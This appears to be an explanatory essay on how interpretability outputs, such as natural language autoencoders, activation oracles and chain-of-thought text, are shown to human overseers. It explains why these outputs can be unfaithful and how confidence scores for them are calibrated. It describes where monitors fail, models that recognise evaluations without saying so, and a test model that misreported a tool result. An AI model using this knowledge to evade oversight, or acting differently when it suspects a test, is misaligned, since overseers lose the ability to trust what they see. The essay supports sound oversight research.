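# Showing Human Overseers Interpretability Results That May Be Unfaithful

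## What overseers are shown, and what can be wrong with it

Interpretability is the study of what AI models learn and why they behave as they do. Its older tools produce graphs and lists of numbers that take training to read. Some newer tools produce sentences in plain English, which developers have started to read when they check a model before release. These sentences are convenient, but some are false, and it is often unclear which. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

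Overseers are exposed to that risk. They read what the tools produce and decide whether to accept a model's behaviour, investigate it or stop the model. Nobody can read everything a busy AI system does, so overseers usually rely first on a monitor, an automated system that flags another model's behaviour and is often an AI model itself. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes language-model monitors that review a model's actions, its written reasoning, or both. A flag can trigger an automatic safeguard or, as AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes, a human review.

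In a safety test run by the company Anthropic, its model Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer named Kyle was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. The model could have used the affair for blackmail but didn't, and its written reasoning contained no hint that it took the situation for a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a sentence that a tool generated from the numbers inside the model: "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Suppose a monitor flagged the transcript and a human overseer saw that sentence beside it.

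An overseer cannot tell from the wording whether the sentence is right. If it is, the model's restraint is weak evidence about what it would do outside a test, but an overseer who believes the sentence when it is wrong dismisses a good result.

### Kinds of output

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, and each token passes through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a long list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Activations contain information the model has computed about the text so far, in a form that no person can read directly. An interpretability output is anything a tool reports about this internal processing, and an output in the form of text is called an explanation.

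Overseers can read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, without a special tool, because the model produces it on the way to its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, calls it "a unique opportunity for AI safety", since a monitor can search the text for an intent to misbehave. But the text may not match the process that produced the answer. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short or put errors into it, and the answer often stayed the same. In other experiments they describe, a model followed a biased hint that its reasoning never mentioned. Written reasoning alone may not be enough for oversight. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that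 monitoring depends on are weakening, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning text.

Labels on internal features start with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small number of components, called features, out of a large dictionary. Training does not name the features, so a person or another AI model reads the passages in which a feature is most active and writes a label for what they share. An overseer who sees that a feature labeled "deception" is active is therefore relying on a summary of past examples. The usual check on a label is how well it predicts where the feature will be active in other text. As Šekrst and Geld point out, that check cannot distinguish what a feature does from something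 that merely tends to accompany it, and a label that scores well on one body of text may fail on another.

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) write a prompt that contains a layer number, some placeholder tokens and an ordinary question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They then rescale the target model's activations and add them to the oracle's own activations at the placeholder positions. The oracle was trained on about a million examples: questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words just before or after the position an activation came from. One test used a target model that hints at a secret word, such as "tree", without ever stating it. The oracle named the word more often than earlier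 interpretability tools did, but it still failed in most cases.

One weakness of oracles is that the question can provide a cue to the answer. An oracle asked whether a model inferred that its user speaks Russian can produce a plausible answer from the wording alone. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid this cue because they aren't given a question.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

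*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA). The sentence in the Kyle transcript came from an NLA. An NLA consists of a verbalizer, which turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor, which turns the text back into an activation.

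1. The target model, which stays frozen throughout, reads a passage. The researchers take its activation *h* at one chosen layer for one token.
2. The verbalizer, a copy of the target model, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description. The activation sits in the prompt where the numbers for a word would normally go. The verbalizer writes an explanation of four or five short snippets.
3. The reconstructor, another copy of the target model that ends at the chosen layer, reads the explanation and nothing else. It produces an estimate *ĥ* of the original activation.
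4. The squared distance between *h* and *ĥ* is the rebuilding error. Ordinary regression adjusts the reconstructor to shrink it. Reinforcement learning adjusts the verbalizer, which earns a higher reward the smaller the error is.

Two untrained copies make little progress in this training, because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word and produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read passages and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, then trained both parts on those summaries. During later training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned there. The readable English comes from the warm start and the penalty, because the rebuilding error does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. The summaries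 were themselves guesses about a model's processing, and the researchers acknowledge that they introduce unknown biases.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation over the collection of texts. A reconstructor that ignored the explanation and always returned *h̄* would score 0, and perfect rebuilding would score 1. The warm start typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the remaining squared error is 30 per cent of what always returning *h̄* would leave. This does not mean that 70 per cent of the sentences are true, because FVE compares lists of numbers over many activations at once and does not score the truth of individual sentences.

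### Why good rebuilding does not make a sentence true

The reconstructor needs text that identifies which activation to rebuild. Šekrst and Geld argue that identifying a state is different from describing what it does, and that training rewards only the first. Their example is an explanation that reads, in effect, that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. If the list of words is already enough to identify the activation, the claim about softening bad news adds nothing to the score. Replacing that claim with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words shift the rebuilt activation.

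Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tried this kind of substitution on a released NLA, replacing one claim at a time with a false alternative. The rebuilding score often did not change. Dingeto calls a claim grounded when the score depends on it, and treats this as separate from whether the claim is true. In artificial texts whose full content Dingeto knew in advance, the score depended on some false wording because the verbalizer and the reconstructor had developed a private code. Replacing the reconstructor with one trained separately removed most of the score's dependence on the coded wording, but not its dependence on true claims.

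Longer training does not obviously help. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained NLAs on three open models and found that claims unsupported by the text became more common as reconstruction improved. One source passage gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation instead gave "Kristopher Ellis" and later "Tracy Ellzell". "Ellzell" shares several letters with "Grizzell", and a near miss like this may well help the reconstructor while misleading a reader.

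Some evidence points the other way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from explanations and found that losing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than losing a false one. The rate of false claims in their own NLAs also stayed roughly flat over training. But the deletion effect was noisy, and they consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim. False claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score tracks how close a claim is to the text's topic, and that true claims score better because they tend to be the closest. Their reading seems the better one, given what happened when Dingeto changed the claims.

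### Three questions that one figure can blur

If the sentence in the Kyle transcript were labelled "80% reliable", an overseer could think the figure refers to whether the explanation's claims about the text are true, whether the explanation describes the model's processing, or whether the model is misbehaving. The overseer can settle the first question by reading the transcript. The second requires independent evidence from inside the model, ideally from an experiment that alters the activation and measures what changes. The third depends on what the model did, what its instructions were and what harm could follow.

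Two cases from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show how far the answers can diverge. In one, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which was a fault whatever its intent, because its instructions told it to report results accurately. The NLA explanations contained references to deception. If an overseer had read in one of them that the tool returned 492 and that the model was planning to deceive the user, the first claim would have been true but the second probably false. The references to deception appeared only at the misreported answer and not in the tokens before it, so the researchers read them as the model registering a mismatch. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output,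 indicated that the model had computed 491 in advance and drawn on that more strongly than on the tool's result.

In the other case, which involves no misconduct, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The NLA explanation at the line break pointed to a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". It also quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which is nowhere in the prompt. To test the plan, the researchers rewrote the explanation around a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The model then dropped "rabbit", and about half the time it rhymed on "mouse" or "house". The researchers acknowledge that the edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, so the test is only moderate support for the plan. Still, the explanation was fairly well supported about the model's processing,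 even though it was wrong about the text.

Most published figures on NLA errors concern claims about the input text. Lek and colleagues state that their measures assess whether the source supports a claim, not whether the claim matches the model's internal computation, and the claims that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted were all about the input. This focus is understandable because false statements about a transcript are easy to catch. Anthropic acknowledges that false statements about a model's reasoning are harder to verify, and these are the errors an overseer most wants to know about. A reader can tell from the Kyle transcript that the scenario is artificial, but not that the model took it to be a test. Šekrst and Geld observe that a state that tracks artificial-looking prompts would respond to many of the same experiments as a belief in being under test.

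### Terms for explanations, readers and alarms

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the processing that produced the model's behaviour. Dingeto uses the word more narrowly, for single claims that are both true of an activation and grounded in it. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. A confabulation is a false claim that an interpretability tool outputs as if it had come from the model, like the phrase about the white jacket. Fluent confabulations are a problem mainly because they are plausible.

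A confidence figure is calibrated when it matches how often the statements it marks are true, so about 70 per cent of sentences marked "70%" should be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that their measure of whether a model suspects a test is not calibrated. A reading of 20 per cent does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20 per cent of the time, and they recommend the measure only for comparing conditions. Discrimination is the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, whatever the overall level of trust. If 60 per cent of sentences were true, a display that put "60%" on every sentence would be perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination, so it would not help an overseer choose which sentence to doubt.

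Overtrust means acting on an output more than its reliability warrants. Overtrust in an alarm can involve too much compliance (acting when it sounds) or too much reliance (not acting when it is silent). One can change without the other. For example, an overseer who is tired of false alarms may ignore flags but still treat an unflagged transcript as safe.

Signal detection theory describes how people and machines pick out a signal from noise. It sorts each case by whether the problem is present and whether the monitor flags it. Somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as the problem, which in the table is misbehaviour by the model.

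| | The model is misbehaving | The model is not misbehaving |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags the case | Hit | False alarm |
| The monitor stays silent | Miss | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of real problems that the monitor flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, multiplies the hit rate by the share of harmless cases that the monitor doesn't flag, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero despite its perfect hit rate. The hit rate and false alarm rate alone don't determine the share of flags that are correct, called the predictive value, because it also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that have the problem.

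## Estimating how far an output can be relied on

A reliability display is any figure, word or mark that indicates how far an overseer should trust an output. It is based on an earlier estimate and can be no better than that estimate.

Checking an estimate of reliability requires cases with known answers. A claim about the input text can be checked against the text, but there is no similar record of what a model has computed, so researchers usually train a model to have a hidden property and test whether a tool finds it. Much of the evidence therefore comes from properties that researchers created deliberately, and it may not apply to problems that arise unintentionally.

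### Confidence scores for activation oracles

An activation oracle answers in plain sentences, without any measure of how certain the answer is. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways of adding a confidence figure. It uses the hidden-word test from Karvonen and colleagues because every case has an exact answer. Twenty copies of a target model each learned to hide a different word. The researchers gave each copy 100 prompts, such as "Hint me", and asked the oracle three differently worded questions about each prompt, giving 6,000 samples for each combination of method and oracle. The four oracles came from two model families and had between 8 and 27 billion parameters. They received activations from the last ten tokens of a prompt but never its text. Without the activations, no method could have been right more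 than one time in twenty.

The five methods get their figure from different places:

- Answer probability: the oracle answers once, and the confidence is the probability it gave to the answer word.
- Agreement: the oracle answers the same question twenty times with some randomness. The most frequent word counts as the answer, and its share of the twenty is the confidence.
- Written number: after answering, the oracle writes how confident it is on a scale from 0 to 100.
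- Scored labels: the question is the same, but the oracle cannot write freely. The researchers read off the probability it gives to each of five labels, from "very low" to "very high".
- Forced choice: the researchers compute how probable each of the twenty candidate words is as the oracle's answer and rescale the results to add up to 1. The top word is the answer, and its share is the confidence.

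Two measures show how good such a figure is. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into ten bins by stated confidence and compares, in each bin, the average confidence with the share of right answers:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) · |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total. One of the oracles gave its confidence as "100" on essentially every sample and was right 22 per cent of the time, so its ECE was 0.78. The other measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance performance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Torrielli and colleagues report both measures because ECE measures calibration and AUROC measures discrimination.

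The table gives the lowest and highest result across the four oracles.

| Method | Share of right answers | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | 0.22–0.43 | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Scored labels (probability of "very high") | 0.22–0.43 | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Answer probability | 0.22–0.43 | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement over twenty samples | 0.22–0.43 | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
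| Forced choice from a known list | 0.53–0.65 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence number that an oracle writes is useless, and for one oracle it was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones. Torrielli and colleagues attribute this to chat models' tendency to state high confidence regardless of the facts. The scored labels come from the same question and do carry a signal, so the oracle's probabilities reflect some of its uncertainty even though the number it writes does not.

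In one pair of samples, the target model was hiding the word "blue". The oracle named the word in one sample and gave a wrong answer in the other, and both times it wrote that it was 100 per cent confident. Agreement across twenty repeats was 75 per cent for the right answer, which came up fifteen times, and 10 per cent for the wrong one, which was the most common answer in its sample but came up only twice. An overseer who saw only the oracle's written confidence would have no reason to treat the two answers differently.

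### Why the best method needs a list

Forced choice does best because it stops the oracle from giving generic words instead of the secret. In nearly all the wrong free-text answers, the oracle named none of the twenty candidates and wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. Forced choice found the hidden word in a third to a half of those same samples, so the activations held more information than the written answers showed. If an auditor kept only the more confident half of the forced-choice answers, at least nine in ten would be right for every oracle.

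Auditors usually don't have a list of candidate answers. An auditor who suspects a model of hiding one of twenty known things can write them down, but one who wants to find out whether a model has a hidden objective doesn't know what to list and has no labelled examples of it. A list that omits the true answer could do harm, because forced choice always returns one of the candidates and its confidence only compares them with each other.

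Without a list or labels, only answer probability and agreement are available. Torrielli and colleagues argue that ranking the answers well then matters more than a calibrated percentage, because the auditor will check answers by hand, starting with the most confident. Agreement is safer for calibration, but it requires twenty answers instead of one, although ten give most of the benefit. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) filter out answers with low agreement.

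A few labelled cases help with calibration. Five hidden words with known answers were enough to tune the randomness of the sampling, and the best setting differed between oracles. With more labels, a simple correction curve can map raw confidence onto observed accuracy. On one oracle, this cut the calibration error of the written confidence from 0.58 to about 0.01. But the correction did not change AUROC, which was close to chance, so the corrected display would show nearly the same confidence for every answer.

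That correction also worked only when the researchers fitted and tested it on samples that shared the same hidden words. When they fitted it on ten words and tested it on the other ten, the error of the written number stayed at about 0.22, and the error of the agreement score rose from 0.06 without correction to 0.09. Some words were about ten times easier to recover than others, which helps explain why the correction did not transfer. A hidden objective differs more from a hidden word than hidden words differ from each other, so a percentage calibrated on this test shouldn't appear beside an answer about objectives as if it meant the same thing.

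### Consistent answers that are wrong

Agreement measures how consistent an oracle is, and a consistent oracle can be wrong. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, gave a model arithmetic problems and asked an oracle which number the model was about to produce. Their longer write-up, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, reports that the oracle kept returning "10" and "12", even when the true answer was 138 or −8369. The researchers did not compute agreement scores, but an oracle that falls back on the same few answers could easily give the same one twenty times, producing high agreement on an answer unrelated to the activation.

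Vague answers are another problem because they are hard to mark wrong, so measured accuracy depends heavily on how strict the grader is. Across 77 probes of a model's reasoning, 49.4 per cent of the oracle's answers were generic. A typical one was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which fits most mathematics problems. Specific answers were often invented. On a problem about melting ice cubes, the oracle wrote that the model was considering the number of eggs laid by two hens.

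Even a correct answer may not come from the model's internal state. Because an oracle is trained to predict nearby words, it can answer by restating them, which Jakkli and colleagues call text inversion. It is also a capable language model, so it can answer from its own training. When Jakkli and colleagues asked about topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle did at least as well without activations as with them.

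One of their tests separated the text from the model's internal state. They gave a model a puzzle that was either complete or missing a key fact, then inserted exactly the same words into its reasoning in both conditions. An oracle that read the model's state should have given different verdicts in the two conditions, but the oracle they tested gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. It also reported missing information 59 per cent of the time when nothing was missing. In another test, the oracle's AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.60 at detecting when a model had changed its answer to please the user. A simple classifier reached 0.77 on the same activations, although the researchers scored it on its own training data.

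The hidden-word results are stronger partly because the hidden word never appears in the text, so an oracle that copies nearby text is always wrong. Torrielli and colleagues found that agreement and answer probability usually gave these copied answers lower confidence than right ones. The scores therefore catch some text inversion, at least when copying leads to an error, but they offer no protection when copying happens to produce a correct-sounding answer. Jakkli and colleagues recommend, as standard checks, using tasks that nearby text cannot solve and running the oracle without activations to see whether its answers get worse.

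Tests with planted secrets can also overstate how well a tool works, because researchers start from a clean model. In the hidden-word test, the oracle and the target were trained from the same ordinary chat model, and only the target learned the secret. A developer auditing its own model may not have a clean version. In a LessWrong post on oracles trained without a safe base model, researchers built oracles from models that already had the odd behaviour, and these oracles rarely identified it.

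### Three cues in NLA explanations

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) do not produce a confidence score, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for cues that could serve as one. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then split each explanation into claims and judged them against the document.

Claims about themes held up more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean history, an explanation might correctly state that the text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty but wrongly name a particular chronicle as one of its sources. Even the false claims were usually related to the subject. It is therefore sensible to trust an explanation's themes more than its details, but overseers mostly need help with the details, since a transcript's theme is usually plain from the transcript itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues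 similarly note that a language model given the full text would probably pass their broader accuracy tests.

Claims that recurred were also more likely to be true. The researchers took explanations at the last ten tokens of each document and counted how often a claim from the final token had appeared at the earlier ones. Recurrence resembles agreement, except that the repeats come from neighbouring activations instead of repeated answers. Some true information shows up in only one place, so an overseer who trusted only recurring claims could discard an important one. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also used models with a secret word and found that explanations mentioned the word far more often at the start of the model's reply than anywhere else.

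The remaining cue, the effect of deleting a claim on rebuilding, is only a weak check on any single claim. A forum post, *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward*, trained an NLA on one open model and found that about 90 per cent of its specific claims, such as names, numbers and quotations, had no support in the text. Swapping those specifics for others of the same kind lowered the fraction of variance explained by 0.219, while swapping the themes lowered it by only 0.072. The gap was wider still on checkpoints that Anthropic had released. This is one person's work, and it tested swapping rather than deleting, but the details that contribute most to rebuilding seem to be the ones most likely to be false, so a high contribution is a poor reason to believe a claim.

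An explanation can be informative as a whole even when most of its claims lack support, so it also matters whether an estimate applies to a claim or to a whole explanation. Lek and colleagues found that 76 to 93 per cent of the claims in four released NLAs were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Yet a separate model that read only the explanation picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97 to 99 per cent of the time. Some claims counted as unsupported may also be true, since a correct statement about what the model was planning could be missing from the text.

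Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested all three cues only on claims about the input text, so the cues provide no evidence about claims that describe what a state does, which are the ones an overseer would act on. Šekrst and Geld argue that NLAs identify states without explaining them. They propose that a description of what a state does should count only if something observable would fail if the description were false. Anthropic advises treating NLA findings as hypotheses and confirming them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld accept this for ordinary behaviour but point out that there may be nothing against which to confirm findings about hidden objectives in a production model.

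### Tests with known answers about the model

Some researchers have built tests in which the known answer is a fact about the model rather than the text. Bazzani and Mossing showed an open model, Qwen3-8B, thirty multiple-choice questions with a black square marking the correct option, then one question with the square on a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again. If the answer changed, the square had influenced the first answer. A judge then read an NLA explanation of the activation at the last square and decided whether the model had been misled.

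This comes close to what an overseer wants to know, but the results are discouraging. Scores on the test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of the researchers' changes to the method clearly raised them. They also cite an experiment in which several tools, including NLAs, were no more useful than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. One possible reason they give is that activations contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise.

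They got better results in another test, where they asked Qwen3-8B to name the native language of an essay's author, the age group of a blogger or the period of a book. For almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, the model was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text. The explanations revealed something the model could not report when asked directly. This advantage may shrink with better models, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone.

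An NLA's performance on the book-period test, and on one that looked for a plausible method behind a mathematics answer, declined in later training while rebuilding kept improving. A higher fraction of variance explained therefore does not show that explanations have become more useful for an audit. Bazzani and Mossing also added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones. Using this briefly at the end of training made checkable claims more accurate with little loss elsewhere, but using it throughout made the explanations vague and full of hedges. Because a tool can raise its share of true claims by claiming less, an accuracy figure means little unless overseers also know something about how specific the claims were.

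According to the sentence in the Kyle transcript, a model thought it was being tested. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a model to check claims of that kind. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it thought a prompt was an evaluation, and to stop mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. On one set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5 per cent of answers. This rose to 94 per cent when the instructions described the session as an evaluation and fell to zero when they ruled that out.

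The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations computed before it appeared, using tools built on the original model so that none of them could have learned what the sign meant. Across four sets of prompts, the best median AUROC was 0.66 for simple classifiers, 0.72 for the Jacobian Lens (a tool that translates an activation into likely words) and 0.63 for activation oracles. Each figure is the best of many variants, which makes the tools look better than they are, and on one set of prompts none of the three did better than chance. The best oracle variant had to choose between "evaluation" and "deployment". Such a list of possible answers is easy to write for a yes-or-no question, but it did not produce the accuracy seen with hidden words.

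Donnelly and colleagues did not test NLAs, and their model would be a poor guide to the Kyle case because it mostly reacted to prompts that look like exam questions. The closest of the sixteen sets to the Kyle test was a set of insider-threat scenarios. In that set, the sign appeared in under 1 per cent of answers, even when the instructions described the session as an evaluation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no such known answer, so they checked whether their measure moved in the right direction. They drew fifty random tokens from each response and counted the model as suspecting a test if any of the fifty explanations indicated it. Two authors graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic grader 97 per cent of the time. This agreement shows that the grader classified the explanations accurately, but it doesn't show whether the explanations were right. In the blackmail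 test, some responses openly mentioned the suspicion, yet explanations of the tokens right next to those words gave no sign of it. An overseer therefore shouldn't conclude that the model suspected nothing because an explanation doesn't mention testing.

### Two different questions about written reasoning

For written reasoning, researchers can measure whether the text helps somebody predict what the model will do. Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, introduced a score for this called normalized simulatability gain (NSG). A second model, the predictor, sees a question and the first model's answer. It then guesses how the first model will answer a similar question, once without the written reasoning and once with it:

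NSG = (*a*_with − *a*_without) / (1 − *a*_without)

Here *a* is the share of guesses that match the first model's actual answers. If the predictor is right 70 per cent of the time without the reasoning and 79 per cent with it, the reasoning adds 9 of the 30 missing points, so NSG is 30 per cent. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped the predictor for every model they tested.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, measured scores of 30 to 38 per cent for three open models on seven tasks, such as predicting from a patient's record whether the patient has diabetes. The highest possible score was 64 to 73 per cent, because the models were inconsistent when asked the same question repeatedly. If a model gives the same answer only 60 per cent of the time, nobody can predict its answer more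 reliably than that.

A fall in NSG can therefore mean that the reasoning has become less informative or that the model has become less consistent. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained the models to reason more briefly, and NSG fell in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the models became less consistent. On the diabetes task, one model's NSG dropped from 77 to 12 per cent. The model still presented blood glucose as the main risk factor in its reasoning, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably.

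The average also obscures a worse result on pairs where the model's answer changed from one question to the next. On those pairs, the original models' reasoning made the predictor 2 to 3 points less accurate than it was with no reasoning. An overseer would want to know why the answer changed in these cases. The predictors were AI models, and a person might do better or worse. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats prediction by people or AI judges as a special case of faithfulness and tests both.

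Monitorability is a different property, namely whether a given monitor can detect a given behaviour from the text. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested whether a monitor that read only the reasoning could tell when a user's preference or a misleading cue had changed the answer. The training that reduced NSG left this ability mostly intact. One sentence admitting the influence is enough for the monitor to detect it, but predicting the model's decisions takes much more than that.

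*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that evidence of faithfulness cannot stand in for evidence of monitorability, or the reverse. In the first study, models looked for security flaws in code. Altering an internal direction linked to spotting a flaw changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 for random directions, which is some evidence that the reasoning reflected a real process. But a jury of three AI judges, who saw the code, the reasoning and the reference answer, graded the analyses correctly only 42 per cent of the time, less than the 53 per cent they would have scored by always choosing the most common grade.

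Their second study had the opposite result. A prompt claimed that an expert favoured a wrong answer, and a monitor had to identify the cases where the model had adopted that answer. The monitor was right in all 22 cases, but a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the result is not evidence that the reasoning was faithful or that the monitor needed it. Seven attempts to find a specific place inside the model that controlled the effect all failed. A display that called this reasoning "reliable" because of the monitor's score would wrongly present the monitor's accuracy as evidence of faithfulness.

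### What to record with each estimate

Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about written reasoning briefly state the property claimed and the material examined, and mark each step from evidence to conclusion as supported, unsupported or assumed. Similarly, whoever produces an estimate for an interpretability output should record what the test measured, which cases it covered and what nobody has measured. The last item is the easiest to leave out, but without it readers can mistake a figure for one property for a measure of another.

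For the sentence in the Kyle transcript, the record would read roughly as follows:

- What the test measured: whether NLA explanations mention a test more often when researchers make a situation more test-like, and less often when they make it more realistic.
- Which cases it covered: responses by Claude Opus 4.6 to Anthropic's own evaluations, with real user traffic for comparison, sampled at fifty random tokens each.
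- What nobody has measured: how often a sentence like this one is true, and whether the state behind it is a belief about being tested or only a reaction to artificial-looking text.

That record gives an overseer some reason to look further into the transcript, but it doesn't justify printing a percentage beside the sentence.

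## Deciding whether an explanation informs or only persuades

An overseer who reads that the model suspected a test may judge the Kyle transcript differently, whether or not that claim is true and even if it appears without a percentage. A designer should therefore find out how the explanation alone affects people's judgement before adding a reliability display.

An explanation informs people if it helps them tell right outputs from wrong ones, and only persuades them if it makes them readier to accept any output. Suppose that people who see no explanation accept 60 out of 100 right outputs and 50 out of 100 wrong ones, so 110 of their 200 judgements are correct. If an explanation raises these figures to 75 and 65, people trust the system more but still make 110 correct judgements, so it has only persuaded them. If it raises acceptance of right outputs to 75 and leaves acceptance of wrong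 ones at 50, they make 125 correct judgements, so it has informed them.

A persuasive explanation is easy to mistake for an informative one when the system is usually right. If nine in ten outputs were right, the merely persuasive explanation would raise the share of correct judgements from 59 to 71 per cent, because accepting an output would usually be correct. A fair test needs plenty of wrong outputs and has to count acceptance of right and wrong outputs separately.

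### An experiment with exam answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could not solve the problems, so they had little means of checking an answer themselves. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers from an AI model, judged whether each was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups:

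- No explanation: the answer alone.
- Reasoning trace: the full text that the model, DeepSeek R1, wrote before answering.
- Summary: a short version of that trace.
- One-sided explanation: a case for the answer, which a different model wrote afterwards.
- Arguments for and against: reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong, also written afterwards by the different model.

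They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

False trust = (wrong answers judged correct) / (all answers judged correct)

Someone who accepted answers at random would have a false trust of 50 per cent here, because half the answers were wrong. The measure is not very informative by itself, since a person can also lower it by accepting only the one or two answers that look safest. The table therefore includes the corresponding acceptance rates.

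| What the group saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and increased false trust compared with no explanation. Their figures do not support this, because the group with no explanation had the highest false trust. The researchers acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that these participants knew too little to judge whether an answer was correct when they saw only the answer. If so, the explanations must have helped the other groups judge correctness.

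The acceptance rates lead to the same conclusion. People who saw a trace accepted as many wrong answers as people who saw no explanation, but many more right ones, which is what an informative explanation should achieve. One-sided explanations came closest to persuasion because they raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54 to 58 per cent, but they raised acceptance of right answers more. Arguments for and against left overall acceptance unchanged at 57.3 per cent, but people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

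Few of these differences are statistically reliable. Each group judged about a hundred wrong answers, so the rise from 54 to 58 per cent amounts to about four answers. Every significance test in the paper compares another group with the one that saw arguments for and against, so none compares traces, summaries or one-sided explanations with no explanation. People who saw arguments for and against made more correct judgements than those with no explanation (p = 0.032) and accepted fewer wrong answers than those with one-sided explanations (p = 0.017), but on neither measure did they do significantly better than people who saw traces. The only other significant results concern how helpful people found the explanations. The paper makes fifteen comparisons, and after a standard correction for that number, neither result on judgement would be significant.

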